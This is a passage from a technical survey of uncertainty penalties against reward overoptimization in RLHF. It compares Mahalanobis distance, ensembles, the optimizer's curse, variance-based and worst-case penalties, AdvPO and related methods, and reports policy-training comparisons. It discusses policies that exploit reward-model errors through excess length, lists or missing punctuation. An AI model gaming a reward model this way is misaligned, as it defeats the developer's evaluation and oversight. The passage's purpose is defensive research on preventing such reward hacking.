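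Nonlinear heads or a Gaussian process could allow for that possibility, but nonlinearity doesn't guarantee it. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of full neural networks, and the policies trained on all of their members still wrote much longer summaries.

The Mahalanobis distance flags the long response because nothing in the training data is nearly as long. It would not flag a list, because about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, or roughly 3,500 of the answers used to train the reward models. Only the frequency of lists in the policy's output is unusual, and no estimate of novelty computed for one response at a time can detect a change in frequency.

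A learned bias also explains the preference for lists less well than it explains the preference for length. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did not favour them overall. The reward models may have associated lists with some other quality that annotators liked, or kept the preference from pretraining on the same corpus.

The annotators never compared a formal answer with a casual one, so the labels don't show which is better. If the last layer's random starting weight on tone is positive, the policy earns reward by becoming formal. The Bayesian linear head and the ensemble of linear heads give the formal response a high uncertainty. The width that uses M is close to zero and the Mahalanobis distance is below that of a typical training response, because both are computed from individual responses, half of which were formal.

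The high value from H is useful only if the policy can choose the tone of its response. If the prompt fixes the tone of every acceptable answer, the uncertainty only adds the same amount to each one, as the subject of the prompt did in the earlier two-coordinate example.

The other lightweight estimates are harder to classify. With an exact calculation, Laplace-LoRA should match the first row of the table. The members of an adapter ensemble can disagree on garbled text or tone, unless they share a mistake from the base model. A learned variance output could take any value on garbled text. For length, it would mainly reflect the 25% of comparisons in which the shorter answer was preferred, and for tone, it has no training signal.

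An uncertainty estimate also depends on the point from which it measures distance. Bukharin and colleagues found that a 340-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Suppose a fourth coordinate is 3 for punctuated text and 0 for unpunctuated text, and every training response has punctuation. The labels then give no information about this coordinate's weight. The formula √(zᵀH⁻¹z) adds uncertainty for the coordinate to every ordinary response and none to the exploit, so the penalty would favour the exploit. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it measures from the average response. Subtracting a typical embedding before applying H, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, would also avoid it.

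### When disagreement and distance move in opposite directions

The formal response is close to the training data but has a large uncertainty, so distance and uncertainty can rank responses in opposite orders. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports an experiment in which they ranked whole policies in opposite orders. The experiment used DPO to train three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. A larger β is meant to keep the policy closer to its reference. It then trained each copy further by reinforcement learning against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

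As β increased, average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, and the paper's measure of damage from overoptimization rose from 31 to 43 and then 146. The cosine distance from the centre of the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. Ranking the policies by disagreement would therefore have put them in the correct order of damage, while ranking them by distance would have made the most damaged policy look safest.

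The evidence for this is weak. With three conditions, two unrelated quantities have a one-in-six chance of rising together across all three, so the reported significance level of p < 0.05 cannot be right. All the models come from one family. The average distances and average disagreement also come from different responses, since only the disagreement was measured during reinforcement learning and the distances describe the policies before it. The proposed cause, that a larger β makes the policy's output less varied, has little support because the three policies had almost the same entropy.

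The damage measure also has problems. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward (accuracy) by their starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. But the difference was negative for most of training, so accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. The difference reached −3 million in the condition with the lowest β. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about 10⁻⁷ and turn an accuracy of 36% into 3 million.

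The paper also correlated disagreement with the gap over time within each condition, which would be closer to Zhang and colleagues' test, but it reports the results only as moderate, higher and highest. The experiment illustrates that distance and disagreement can give different warnings, but it is weak evidence that either one tracks the error.

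## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward and choosing the coefficient

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the proxy reward requires a justification beyond having a good uncertainty estimate u. If a developer's beliefs about the true reward are correct and the aim is the highest average true reward, the best response is the one with the highest expected true reward, however uncertain that reward is. The justification for a penalty affects both its form and the size of the coefficient k.

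### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

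Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the option chosen is then often the best one. If the three true values are one point apart, the disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (the original paper gave 0.22). Errors that the options share also reduce it, since they don't affect which option is chosen.

Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is no higher than that of j, so i is overestimated by at least as much as j. The choice of j does not depend on the estimates, so the average error in j's estimate is zero. The average overestimate of i is therefore zero or more.

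Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by posterior mean, the expected true value given the estimates and what was known beforehand. In the previous section's example with normal errors, let the true rewards have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the errors have standard deviation s. The posterior mean is

r̂ − (r̂ − m)·s²/(τ² + s²).

This shrinks the score towards m, and shrinks it more when s is larger. The effect does not require normal distributions. Vaeth (2025) proves that less precise signals move beliefs less from the prior whenever the prior is symmetric and log-concave (its log density curves downward everywhere, as a normal distribution's does) and the errors are symmetric with a single peak.

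Shrinkage can change the ranking of responses only when s differs between them. With m = 0 and τ = 1, a response with r̂ = 3 and s = 2 has a posterior mean of 0.6, while one with r̂ = 2 and s = 0.5 has a posterior mean of 1.6. The second response is the better choice, even without assuming a dislike of risk. A posterior mean already takes all the estimates into account, so a developer who ranks by it should not expect to be disappointed and has no reason to subtract a penalty as well.

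### Why the Laplace approximation needs a penalty

The Laplace approximation does not produce this shrinkage. Its Gaussian is centred at the trained weights and the score is linearized around them, so the average score is exactly r̂, which Yang and colleagues use as the mean. Choosing the response with the highest mean therefore selects the same exploits as before, and the variance has no effect unless it is subtracted from the mean.

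The penalty can do the work that shrinkage would have done. Let v be the posterior variance in the normal example, which is τ²s²/(τ² + s²). With m = 0, the posterior mean equals

r̂ − (r̂/τ²)·v.

This is a variance penalty whose coefficient is r̂/τ². The two responses above have v of 0.8 and 0.2, and their coefficients are 3 and 2. A constant k can approximate shrinkage only among responses with similar scores, but the choice during optimization is mostly among responses that all score high. Shrinkage raises a below-average score, whereas a penalty lowers it further.

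Depending on how the developer trained the reward model, its scores may already be shrunk toward the prior average. Take the earlier two-coordinate example, where the second coordinate never differed within a pair. If training includes the penalty on large weights that corresponds to the prior, the second weight ends at zero and the unfamiliar response (0,3) scores 0, the prior average. Subtracting k·u would then push the score below average with no justification in the model. Without the weight penalty, the second weight stays at its random starting value. A starting value of 1 gives the response a score of 3, which the uncertainty penalty can remove. The first Laplace-LoRA experiments resemble this second case because they trained adapters without weight decay.

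Averaging an ensemble of heads also shrinks the weights somewhat in directions without data, because the average of five random starting weights is typically less than half as large as a single one.

Most strange text is worse than the average response. The loop of "quality and quality", for example, deserves a score well below the average. A normal prior with one mean for all responses instead assumes that an unfamiliar response is as good as the average one, and so shrinks its score toward that mean. A penalty that takes the score below the average can therefore be a crude way of using a more realistic prior.

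### Risk aversion and wrong models

A developer may also want to avoid uncertainty for its own sake. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes a way for a robot to treat its designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, which gives a distribution over reward functions. Maximizing expected reward under this distribution is the same as planning with its mean, which ignores the uncertainty, so the robot instead plans for the worst case among sampled reward functions. In the paper's simulated world, the robot then avoids lava that the designer forgot to mention, but it would also avoid something unexpected and good, such as a pot of gold.

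Risk aversion is more reasonable for errors that many responses share than for independent errors. A deployed model writes millions of responses, so independent errors in their rewards mostly average out. When the policy has learned to repeat an exploit, the same error affects every response that uses it and does not average out. The variance of a single response's reward does not distinguish the two kinds of error.

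The remaining argument is that the posterior may be wrong. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) argues that maximizing expected value is best only if the probability distribution is right. Many guarantees for Bayesian methods require at least one hypothesis to be true, and an average of reward functions that are all somewhat wrong is also somewhat wrong. Even if the true reward function is among the hypotheses, optimizing the average can reduce the true reward while increasing the others. In a rough analysis, Demski finds no general protection against this unless the true function has more than half the weight. *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp, adds that optimal actions usually lie away from the data, where beliefs depend heavily on a prior that is hard to specify.

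This supports a penalty because u is large for responses whose expected reward depends most on the prior and least on the labels. The support is limited because u depends on the model's assumptions. If one of them is wrong, u can still be small, as it was for very long answers in the previous section, and subtracting it does not protect against the error.

### Standard deviation or variance

Suppose response A has a proxy reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has a proxy reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of k standard deviations makes A the better choice once k exceeds 1.25. With a penalty of k times the variance, the threshold is about 1.04. These thresholds are close in value but have different units. Standard deviation is measured in reward points and variance in squared points, so k is a pure number in the first penalty and has units of one over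 points in the second.

Rescaling the rewards affects the two penalties differently. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the standard deviations by 10, so the threshold for the standard deviation coefficient stays at 1.25. But it multiplies the variances by 100. With a variance coefficient of 1, A and B score 1.96 and 2.00 before the rescaling, so B ranks higher. Afterwards they score 16 and −70, so A ranks higher. To keep the original ranking, the developer has to divide the variance coefficient by 10. A variance coefficient that worked for one reward model can therefore fail for another whose scores are more spread out.

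The variance penalty also rises more slowly than the standard-deviation penalty when u is small, and faster when u is large. Raising u from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1k to the standard-deviation penalty but only 0.03k to the variance penalty, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds k to the first and 5k to the second. Variance is the better choice if small values of u are mostly noise and only large ones indicate an error. Bukharin and colleagues concluded that this was true of disagreement between two reward models. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ensemble variance followed the true error most closely among several penalties on a simulated hopping robot, but those errors were in predictions of the robot's movement, not in rewards.

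Variance has two drawbacks. It is harder to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical relative error of 71% with five members, about twice the error for the standard deviation. The variance penalty can also reject a response that is better in every plausible case. If two ensemble members score a response 2 and 10, its mean is 6 and its variance is 16. With k = 1, its penalized score is −10, so it loses to a response that both members score 1. The standard-deviation penalty with k = 1 scores it 2, the lower of the two members' scores.

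In the best-of-n test by Yang and colleagues, large values of k did more harm with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. This does not show which penalty is better, because equal values of k do not mean equal penalties. For a response with u = 0.1, a variance coefficient of 10 subtracts the same amount as a standard-deviation coefficient of 1. If most values of u were below 1, the variance penalty was weaker for most responses at each k, which could explain why large values did less harm with it.

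### A penalty derived from a worst case

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty from the idea that the posterior may be wrong. Let p be the believed distribution of a response's reward. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

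Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero, with the constraint that probabilities add up to one, gives

Q*(r) ∝ p(r)·exp(−r/β).

The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, and shifts more of it when β is small. To find the minimum, write out the logarithm of Q*/p, which is −r/β − log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Multiplying by β and averaging over Q* gives the KL term, −E_Q*[r] − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Its first part cancels the expected reward, leaving

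r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Risk aversion leads to the same formula. Dorka's objective, the average of −exp(−λr), ranks responses exactly as r̃ does when λ = 1/β, so a developer who uses it out of risk aversion makes the same choices as one who uses r̃ out of distrust of the posterior.

If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

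r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty is the start of a series whose later terms depend on skewness and tail weight. Those terms shrink faster than the variance term as β grows, and only the mean μ remains as β goes to infinity. As β goes to zero, the lowest reward dominates the average of exp(−r/β), so for an ensemble r̃ becomes the lowest member's score. The formula therefore covers the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, the three rules that Coste and colleagues tried.

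The variance penalty can be a poor approximation when the ensemble members' scores fall into separate groups. For example, if eight members score a response 5 and two score it 0, the mean and variance are both 4.

| β | Exact r̃ | Variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a score four points below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify that value. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because small ensembles estimate the later terms poorly and a single low score can dominate the exact formula.

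### The optimistic version

The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign. It introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is optimal, with probability exp(r/β) after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes's rule, with the reference policy as the prior, gives a policy proportional to π_ref·E[exp(r/β)]. This is the policy that training on

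β log E[exp(r/β)]

would produce. In the normal case it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty becomes a bonus. On an exponential scale, the chance that a response is excellent counts for more than the equal chance that it is terrible.

A third approach averages the ordinary training objective over the uncertain reward. This leaves the KL term unchanged and replaces the reward with its mean, μ, so uncertainty adds neither a bonus nor a penalty. Bayesian reasoning alone therefore does not determine the sign of the uncertainty term. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking, which is a judgment about which errors matter most.

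### Tying the penalty to the KL coefficient

In the derivation, β sets the adversary's penalty for changing the reward distribution, and in policy training it is the KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues say that these are distinct roles and that they use one value for both for simplicity. They call the resulting coefficient, 1/(2β), a principled default that needs no tuning. A developer could instead use cβ for the adversary, with c chosen separately, which makes the coefficient 1/(2cβ).

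The choice affects which response wins. The table uses responses A and B from above, with the two coefficients tied.

| β | A: μ = 2, σ = 0.2 | B: μ = 3, σ = 1 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | −2.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.0 | B |

The order reverses at β = 0.48. Under the optimistic version, B would score higher at both settings, with 8 against 2.2 at β = 0.1.

Tying the coefficients makes the uncertainty penalty stronger when the KL penalty is weaker. The extra caution makes sense because the policy can then move further from familiar text. Tying them also solves the problem of units. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10 and raises β from 0.5 to 5 to keep the KL penalty in proportion, A and B score 19.6 and 20, so their order is unchanged.

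However, the KL coefficients that developers use can make the tied penalty very large. Coste and colleagues got the best final policies from their variance penalty with β = 0.01, for which the formula gives k = 50. A standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the reward by 12.5 points. The best coefficient in their best-of-n experiments was 0.5, a hundredth as large. This suggests that c should sometimes be far from 1, though it doesn't refute the formula, because the two experiments optimize in different ways. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so there the developer has to choose k directly.

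### Tuning k

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the extremes of the penalty coefficient in a related problem, planning with a learned model of the environment. The planner exploits the model's errors when the coefficient is zero, while at infinity the reward has no effect and the planner stays near the data, which amounts to imitation if the data came from an expert. Similarly, with a reward penalty, k = 0 selects the response with the highest proxy reward, and a very large k selects the one with the lowest u.

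Finding a good value in between requires some access to the true reward. The proxy reward of the selected response is highest at k = 0, because selection then maximizes the proxy reward alone. The highest penalized score also falls as k rises, because u is never negative. Choosing k to maximize either measure would therefore always give k = 0. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons could distinguish between values of k, but as described earlier, such comparisons contain few exploits.

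Researchers usually tune coefficients with the gold reward model. Coste and colleagues report best-of-n results for k = 0.5 because it achieved the highest gold reward, and in their main policy-training results they chose each method's KL coefficient by final gold reward. These results show what a well-chosen coefficient can do, but developers have no gold reward model and may not find an equally good coefficient. The risk is smaller if many values work, as Coste and colleagues found in their best-of-n test.

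A developer can replace the gold model with human judgments, a stronger evaluator, or tasks with checkable answers. Each has drawbacks. Human judgments, for example, can require many comparisons. If one policy truly wins 55% of comparisons against another, it takes about 400 of them to put that win rate two standard errors above 50%. Tuning k for best-of-n takes relatively little compute, because the developer can store r̂ and u for one set of responses and try every k on it. In reinforcement learning, each value of k requires a new training run, and the best k may change with the KL coefficient.

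Taking the lowest score in the ensemble avoids the search for a coefficient, which Coste and colleagues count as a major advantage. But adding members makes this rule more pessimistic even if the true uncertainty stays the same, so the size of the ensemble acts as a hidden coefficient. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the figures from Ben-Haim's notes apply in reverse: the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

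The best coefficient also depends on how strongly the responses are optimized against the reward model. In the normal example, imitating shrinkage required k = r̂/τ², which grows with the scores of the selected responses. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 10 responses is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 12,500 is about 3.9 above, so k should be about two and a half times as large for the best of 12,500. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern in agents trained inside a learned model of their environment, where much longer simulated runs usually improved performance when combined with larger penalties. A developer who tunes k on a short training run or a small n may therefore set it too low for a longer run or a larger n.

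### Normalizing rewards within a group

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. If the developer subtracts k·u first, the advantage of response i is

A_i = [(r̂_i − r̄) − k(u_i − ū)] / (standard deviation of r̂ − k·u within the group),

where r̄ and ū are the group's averages. Only differences in u remain. If u is 5 for every response, the penalty cancels completely, whatever the value of k.

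This cancellation helps when the uncertainty comes from an offset common to all responses to the prompt, such as one caused by an unfamiliar subject. It does harm when the reward model cannot reliably compare any of the responses, because dividing by the standard deviation still gives the group an update of the usual size. By contrast, the weighting that Pan and colleagues use shrinks all the advantages to 71% of their usual size if every response has the same noise variance, equal to half the variance of the group's rewards.

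When only one response is doubtful, subtracting the penalty from its reward can also correct the advantages of the other responses. Suppose the penalty subtracts 14 points from the verbose response in the example from Pan and colleagues and nothing from the other three. The group's average falls from 9 to 5.5, so the advantage of the good response, which has a reward of 8, changes from negative to positive. Reweighting alone could not have made it positive.

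Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four responses have the same proxy reward, but three have u = 0.10 and the fourth has u = 0.14. The fourth response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. These advantages are the same for k = 0.001 and k = 10, because k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. When a group's proxy rewards are nearly equal, even a very small coefficient can make the uncertainty estimate, including its noise, the main training signal.

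## Searching for the worst plausible reward function

A penalty on each response treats the errors in their scores separately, although one wrong weight in the reward model can affect many responses at once. The alternative is to consider every reward function that is plausible given the preference data, and train the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) does this using their last-layer confidence width.

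### The max-min objective

In AdvPO, a reward function is a setting of the last-layer weights φ, and the embeddings stay fixed. The plausible settings form an ellipsoid around the trained weights φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b².

M is the matrix that Zhang and colleagues build from the training embeddings, and b sets the size of the ellipsoid. For each prompt, the method also needs a reference response y_ref, such as the answer that an annotator preferred. It then looks for the policy π that maximizes

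min over φ of { E[φᵀe(x,y)] − E[φᵀe(x,y_ref)] } − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is the policy's own response. The same φ scores every response, so the expression in braces is just φᵀg, with

g = E[e(x,y)] − E[e(x,y_ref)].

To find the minimum, write φ = φ̂ + M^(−1/2)v. The ellipsoid then becomes the ball ‖v‖ ≤ b, and

φᵀg = φ̂ᵀg + vᵀM^(−1/2)g.

This is lowest when v has length b and points directly away from M^(−1/2)g, which gives

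φ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The result is again a lower confidence bound, but on the policy's average lead over the references rather than the score of one response. If the true reward is linear in the embedding and the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the policy's true average lead is at least as large as this bound.

### A corrected reward for each response

PPO needs a reward for each response, whereas the bound depends on an average over all of them. The worst weights connect the two. Substituting the minimizing v gives

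φ_worst = φ̂ − b·M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

so the score of a response under these weights is

r̂(x,y) − b·e(x,y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The gradient of the bound with respect to g is φ_worst, so training can treat these weights as fixed during each update. The developer averages the embeddings to get g, computes φ_worst, scores the responses with it and updates the policy. The new policy changes g and therefore φ_worst, so the developer repeats these steps for the next update.

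The formula also works with H in place of M. In the earlier two-coordinate example, H = [101, 0; 0, 1], and the labels give a lot of information about the first weight but none about the second. If φ̂ = (1,1), b = 1 and g = (3,1), the worst weights are about (0.97, 0.04). The first weight barely changes, the second nearly disappears, and the estimated lead over the references falls from 4 to 2.96.

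A response that deviates from the references by (0,3) now loses 2.87 points, and one that deviates by (0,−3) gains 2.87. A penalty computed separately for each response would lower both by the same amount, because they are equally uncertain. AdvPO raises the score of the (0,−3) response because both errors come from the same weight. If the reward model overvalues the second coordinate, it underrates responses that are low on it.

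The correction takes little arithmetic. M⁻¹g is the same for the whole batch, so each response needs only one more dot product, or 4,096 multiplications for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) reports a reimplementation in which training steps still took about 50% longer with AdvPO than without it.

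### Why one shared reward function is less pessimistic

Let d = e(x,y) − e(x,y_ref) be the deviation of one response, so that g is the average of d. A penalty on each response subtracts b√(dᵀM⁻¹d), while AdvPO subtracts b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the policy's average. The function √(dᵀM⁻¹d) is a norm and therefore convex, so by Jensen's inequality

√(gᵀM⁻¹g) ≤ E[√(dᵀM⁻¹d)].

For the same b, AdvPO never subtracts more than the average of the separate penalties. It subtracts exactly that average when all the responses deviate in the same direction.

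The inequality can be read as a comparison of two adversaries. Separate penalties let the adversary pick a different φ for each response, while AdvPO makes it pick one φ for all of them. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 5 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 5. The worst-case rule of Coste and colleagues takes the lowest score for each response, so a policy that writes both equally often gets an average of 1, even though either reward model alone would give it an average of 3. The KL-based adversary of Hahami and colleagues also acts on each response separately.

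The inequality does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that AdvPO is more effective, because a developer who finds separate penalties too severe can reduce their coefficient. The more important difference is which responses lose reward.

### Deviations that cancel

Suppose half of the policy's responses deviate from the references by (0,3) and the other half by (0,−3). The mean deviation is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing from the policy's average reward. With H and b = 1, penalizing each response separately would subtract 3 points from every response.

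The lenient answer is right if the reward is linear. Let the second coordinate be tone, which never differed within a pair in the earlier example. If the true weight on tone is v, the formal responses gain 3v and the casual ones lose 3v, so the policy's average reward is the same whatever v is, even though the true reward of each response is uncertain. The policy could exploit a wrong weight on tone only by favoring one tone. If all its responses became formal, g would be (0,3) and the full penalty of 3 would apply. AdvPO therefore penalizes only errors that the responses share.

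In practice g comes from a finite batch and is never exactly zero. With 64 responses, its second coordinate would typically be off by 3/√64, or about 0.4. The formula for φ_worst divides by the length of g, so the weight on tone still changes by the full b. If the batch contains more formal than casual responses, every formal response loses 3 points and every casual one gains 3. The next batch may reverse this. Over many batches the corrections push a drifting policy back towards balance, but they also add noise to training.

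Because of this leniency, the penalty misses an exploit when deviations in both directions are bad. Suppose the second coordinate is length, and half the answers are three units too long and half are three units too short. A linear reward function that lowers the reward for long answers must raise it for short ones, so no φ in the ellipsoid lowers the reward for both. Separate penalties would still apply to both. The same happens if the right tone depends on the prompt and the policy writes casual legal letters and formal jokes, because a single weight on tone cannot lower the reward for both.

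A rare exploit can also escape. Suppose the labels say nothing about either of two coordinates, the matrix is the identity and b = 1. If 99% of responses deviate by (3,0) and 1% by (0,3), then g = (2.97, 0.03). The ellipsoid limits the total change in the weights, and almost all of it goes to the first coordinate. The common responses lose 3 points and the rare ones only 0.03, although a separate penalty would subtract 3 from each. If the rare responses are a newly discovered exploit, AdvPO hardly discourages them until they become common. (If the other 99% had not deviated at all, the rare ones would lose the full 3 points.)

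### What the reference responses do

For any fixed φ, subtracting the references' reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it affects which φ is worst. If a prompt is about an unfamiliar subject, that subject appears in the embeddings of both the response and its reference, so it cancels in g. This removes the undetermined offset between prompts.

The references also set the point at which the penalty is zero, because a policy whose mean embedding matches theirs has a lead of zero under every φ. Moving away from them raises the worst-case lead above zero only if the predicted gain φ̂ᵀg is larger than the penalty b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), so the policy stays close to the references where the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

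If the references are poor, the bound therefore guarantees only that the policy is better than poor answers, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from them. For example, if the references are long and rambling, concise answers are penalized and long ones are not. Zhang and colleagues require the references to have a positive true reward on average, but this condition has no fixed meaning because comparisons do not determine where zero is. A more useful requirement would be that the references are at least as good as the responses the policy writes before training.

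"Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation" suggests using answers that annotators preferred, or responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, as references. It also compares AdvPO with and without references. On Reddit summaries, where the paper describes the references as good, the version with references won 74% of comparisons and lost 17%. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, where the references vary in quality, that version won 36.5% and lost 30.5%, a gap that could easily arise by chance with 200 prompts.

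References must also come from outside the current batch. GRPO compares each response with the average of its own group, and Ono and colleagues point out that these differences sum to zero under any weights. An adversary with one φ cannot lower their sum, so the max-min problem would have no effect.

### Setting b

A larger b makes the ellipsoid more likely to contain the true weights, but it also makes the policy more cautious. Zhang and colleagues tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 and chose the value that kept the uncertainty of the policy's responses stable late in training and gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. Without a gold reward model, that reward has to come from the proxy, which favours a small b, so the uncertainty check is the only guard against setting b too low. If the uncertainty doesn't rise on an exploit, the penalty won't discourage the exploit and the tuning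 procedure won't detect it.

These values can also be too small, because M counts single responses instead of comparisons. The earlier example with 100 pairs needed a b of about 10, but the largest value here is √15, or about 3.9.

Subtracting the correction shrinks the rewards, which acts like a lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the corrected rewards using a ratio of running averages. That ratio depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, and rescaling also changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. The same b may therefore have a different effect with another reward model.

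### An adversary for each response

One shared reward function gives a single direction of correction. The correction differs between responses according to how far each embedding extends in that direction, but it does not follow each response's own uncertainty, as the 99-to-1 example shows. Ono and colleagues are therefore partly right to argue that a single direction cannot distinguish reliable responses from unreliable ones.

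Their method, SignCert-PO, gives the adversary a separate choice of weights for each response, within a distance ε of the trained ones. It uses a version of GRPO that does not divide the advantage A_j by the standard deviation. If ē is the group's average embedding, the worst case is

A_j − ε‖e_j − ē‖ if A_j > 0, and A_j + ε‖e_j − ē‖ if A_j < 0.

For a response that scores above average, this is a per-response penalty with the rest of the group as its reference. But if a response scores below average, being unusual increases its advantage. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a low score to a loop of "quality and quality". A large enough distance turns the loop's negative advantage positive, and training then makes the loop more likely.

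Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of the advantages changes sign, and they tried shares from 10% to 50%. This share does not depend on how reliable the reward model is. Their distance also treats all directions alike, so SignCert-PO can work without the preference data but cannot use the information in the data about each direction. For developers who have the data, they derive a version that uses H instead.

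### Other sets of plausible rewards

A developer can replace the ellipsoid with a short list of reward functions. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* uses the heads of one reward model and maximizes

w·J(main reward estimate) + (1 − w)·min over heads j of J(head j),

where J is the usual training objective and w is between 0 and 1. Written this way, one head has to be worst for the policy as a whole, as in AdvPO. However, the paper's discussion speaks of selecting the minimum reward, and doing that for each response would be the more pessimistic rule of Coste and colleagues. The paper keeps the main estimate in the objective because a pure worst case tends to give mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on how well the set models the uncertainty. The second reason applies equally to AdvPO's ellipsoid.

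Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use no embeddings in their main method. They admit every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 there. Any such function is then

R = ρ·r̂ + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z is uncorrelated with r̂ and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The adversary chooses Z to be low on the responses that the policy has made more likely, and the worst average reward is

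ρ·E_π[r̂] − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − E_π[r̂]²).

Here χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The penalty is zero if the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by 1 + c·r̂ for some constant c. It grows as the policy departs from that pattern, for instance by concentrating on a few top-scoring responses. The worst-case reward has no lower limit on responses that the reference policy never produces.

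This set is much broader than AdvPO's because it includes functions that no one would consider plausible. Liu and colleagues recognize the danger of excessive caution and also offer a version restricted to rewards that are linear in known features. They know of no principled way to choose ρ. For their language-model experiment, they tried several values and chose 0.4, which gives the proxy reward a weight of 0.4 and the penalty a weight of 0.92.

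*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes the adversary's target to regret, the gap between the policy and the best possible policy under the same reward function, and minimizes the worst-case regret. In the version used for training, the adversary may change the rewards for a prompt by a total of δ. In the worst case, it raises the reward of the response with the highest r̂ − δπ, where π is that response's current probability. This favors responses that have a high estimated reward but that the policy rarely produces.

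Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with proxy rewards of 3 and 2, and δ = 2. Maximizing the worst-case reward gives each response a probability of 50%, because the adversary lowers the reward of whichever response is more likely. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives the first a probability of 75%, so the policy follows the proxy more closely. But δ is the same budget for every response, so this method cannot single out an exploit on which the reward model is unusually uncertain.

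## Results of training policies with an uncertainty penalty

Researchers have trained policies with several of these penalties, and almost all report better results than training without one. This improvement doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate itself helped if the baseline policy was trained past its best point, because any constraint on the policy would then look helpful.

Suppose that without an uncertainty penalty, the true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the first 500 steps, then falls steadily to 0 at step 1,500. Halving the learning rate would leave the policy at step 1,500 roughly where it would have been at step 750, with a true reward of 0.75. The slower run has a higher true reward at step 1,500, although it uses no information about uncertainty and its best checkpoint is no better. A fair baseline therefore needs a well-chosen KL coefficient and stopping point. It should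 also use the same reward model as the penalized run, since a better reward model improves the policy even without the penalty.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Zhang and colleagues directly compared the most methods. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies against reward models of the same size, using human preferences from the HH-RLHF dialogues and the Reddit summaries. They compared pairs of policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted.

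The table gives the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. The width penalty subtracts each response's last-layer width from its reward, and the two ensemble penalties also treat each response separately.

| Policy | Compared with | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width penalty | Plain PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| Width penalty | Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter reward models | +8.5 | +38 |
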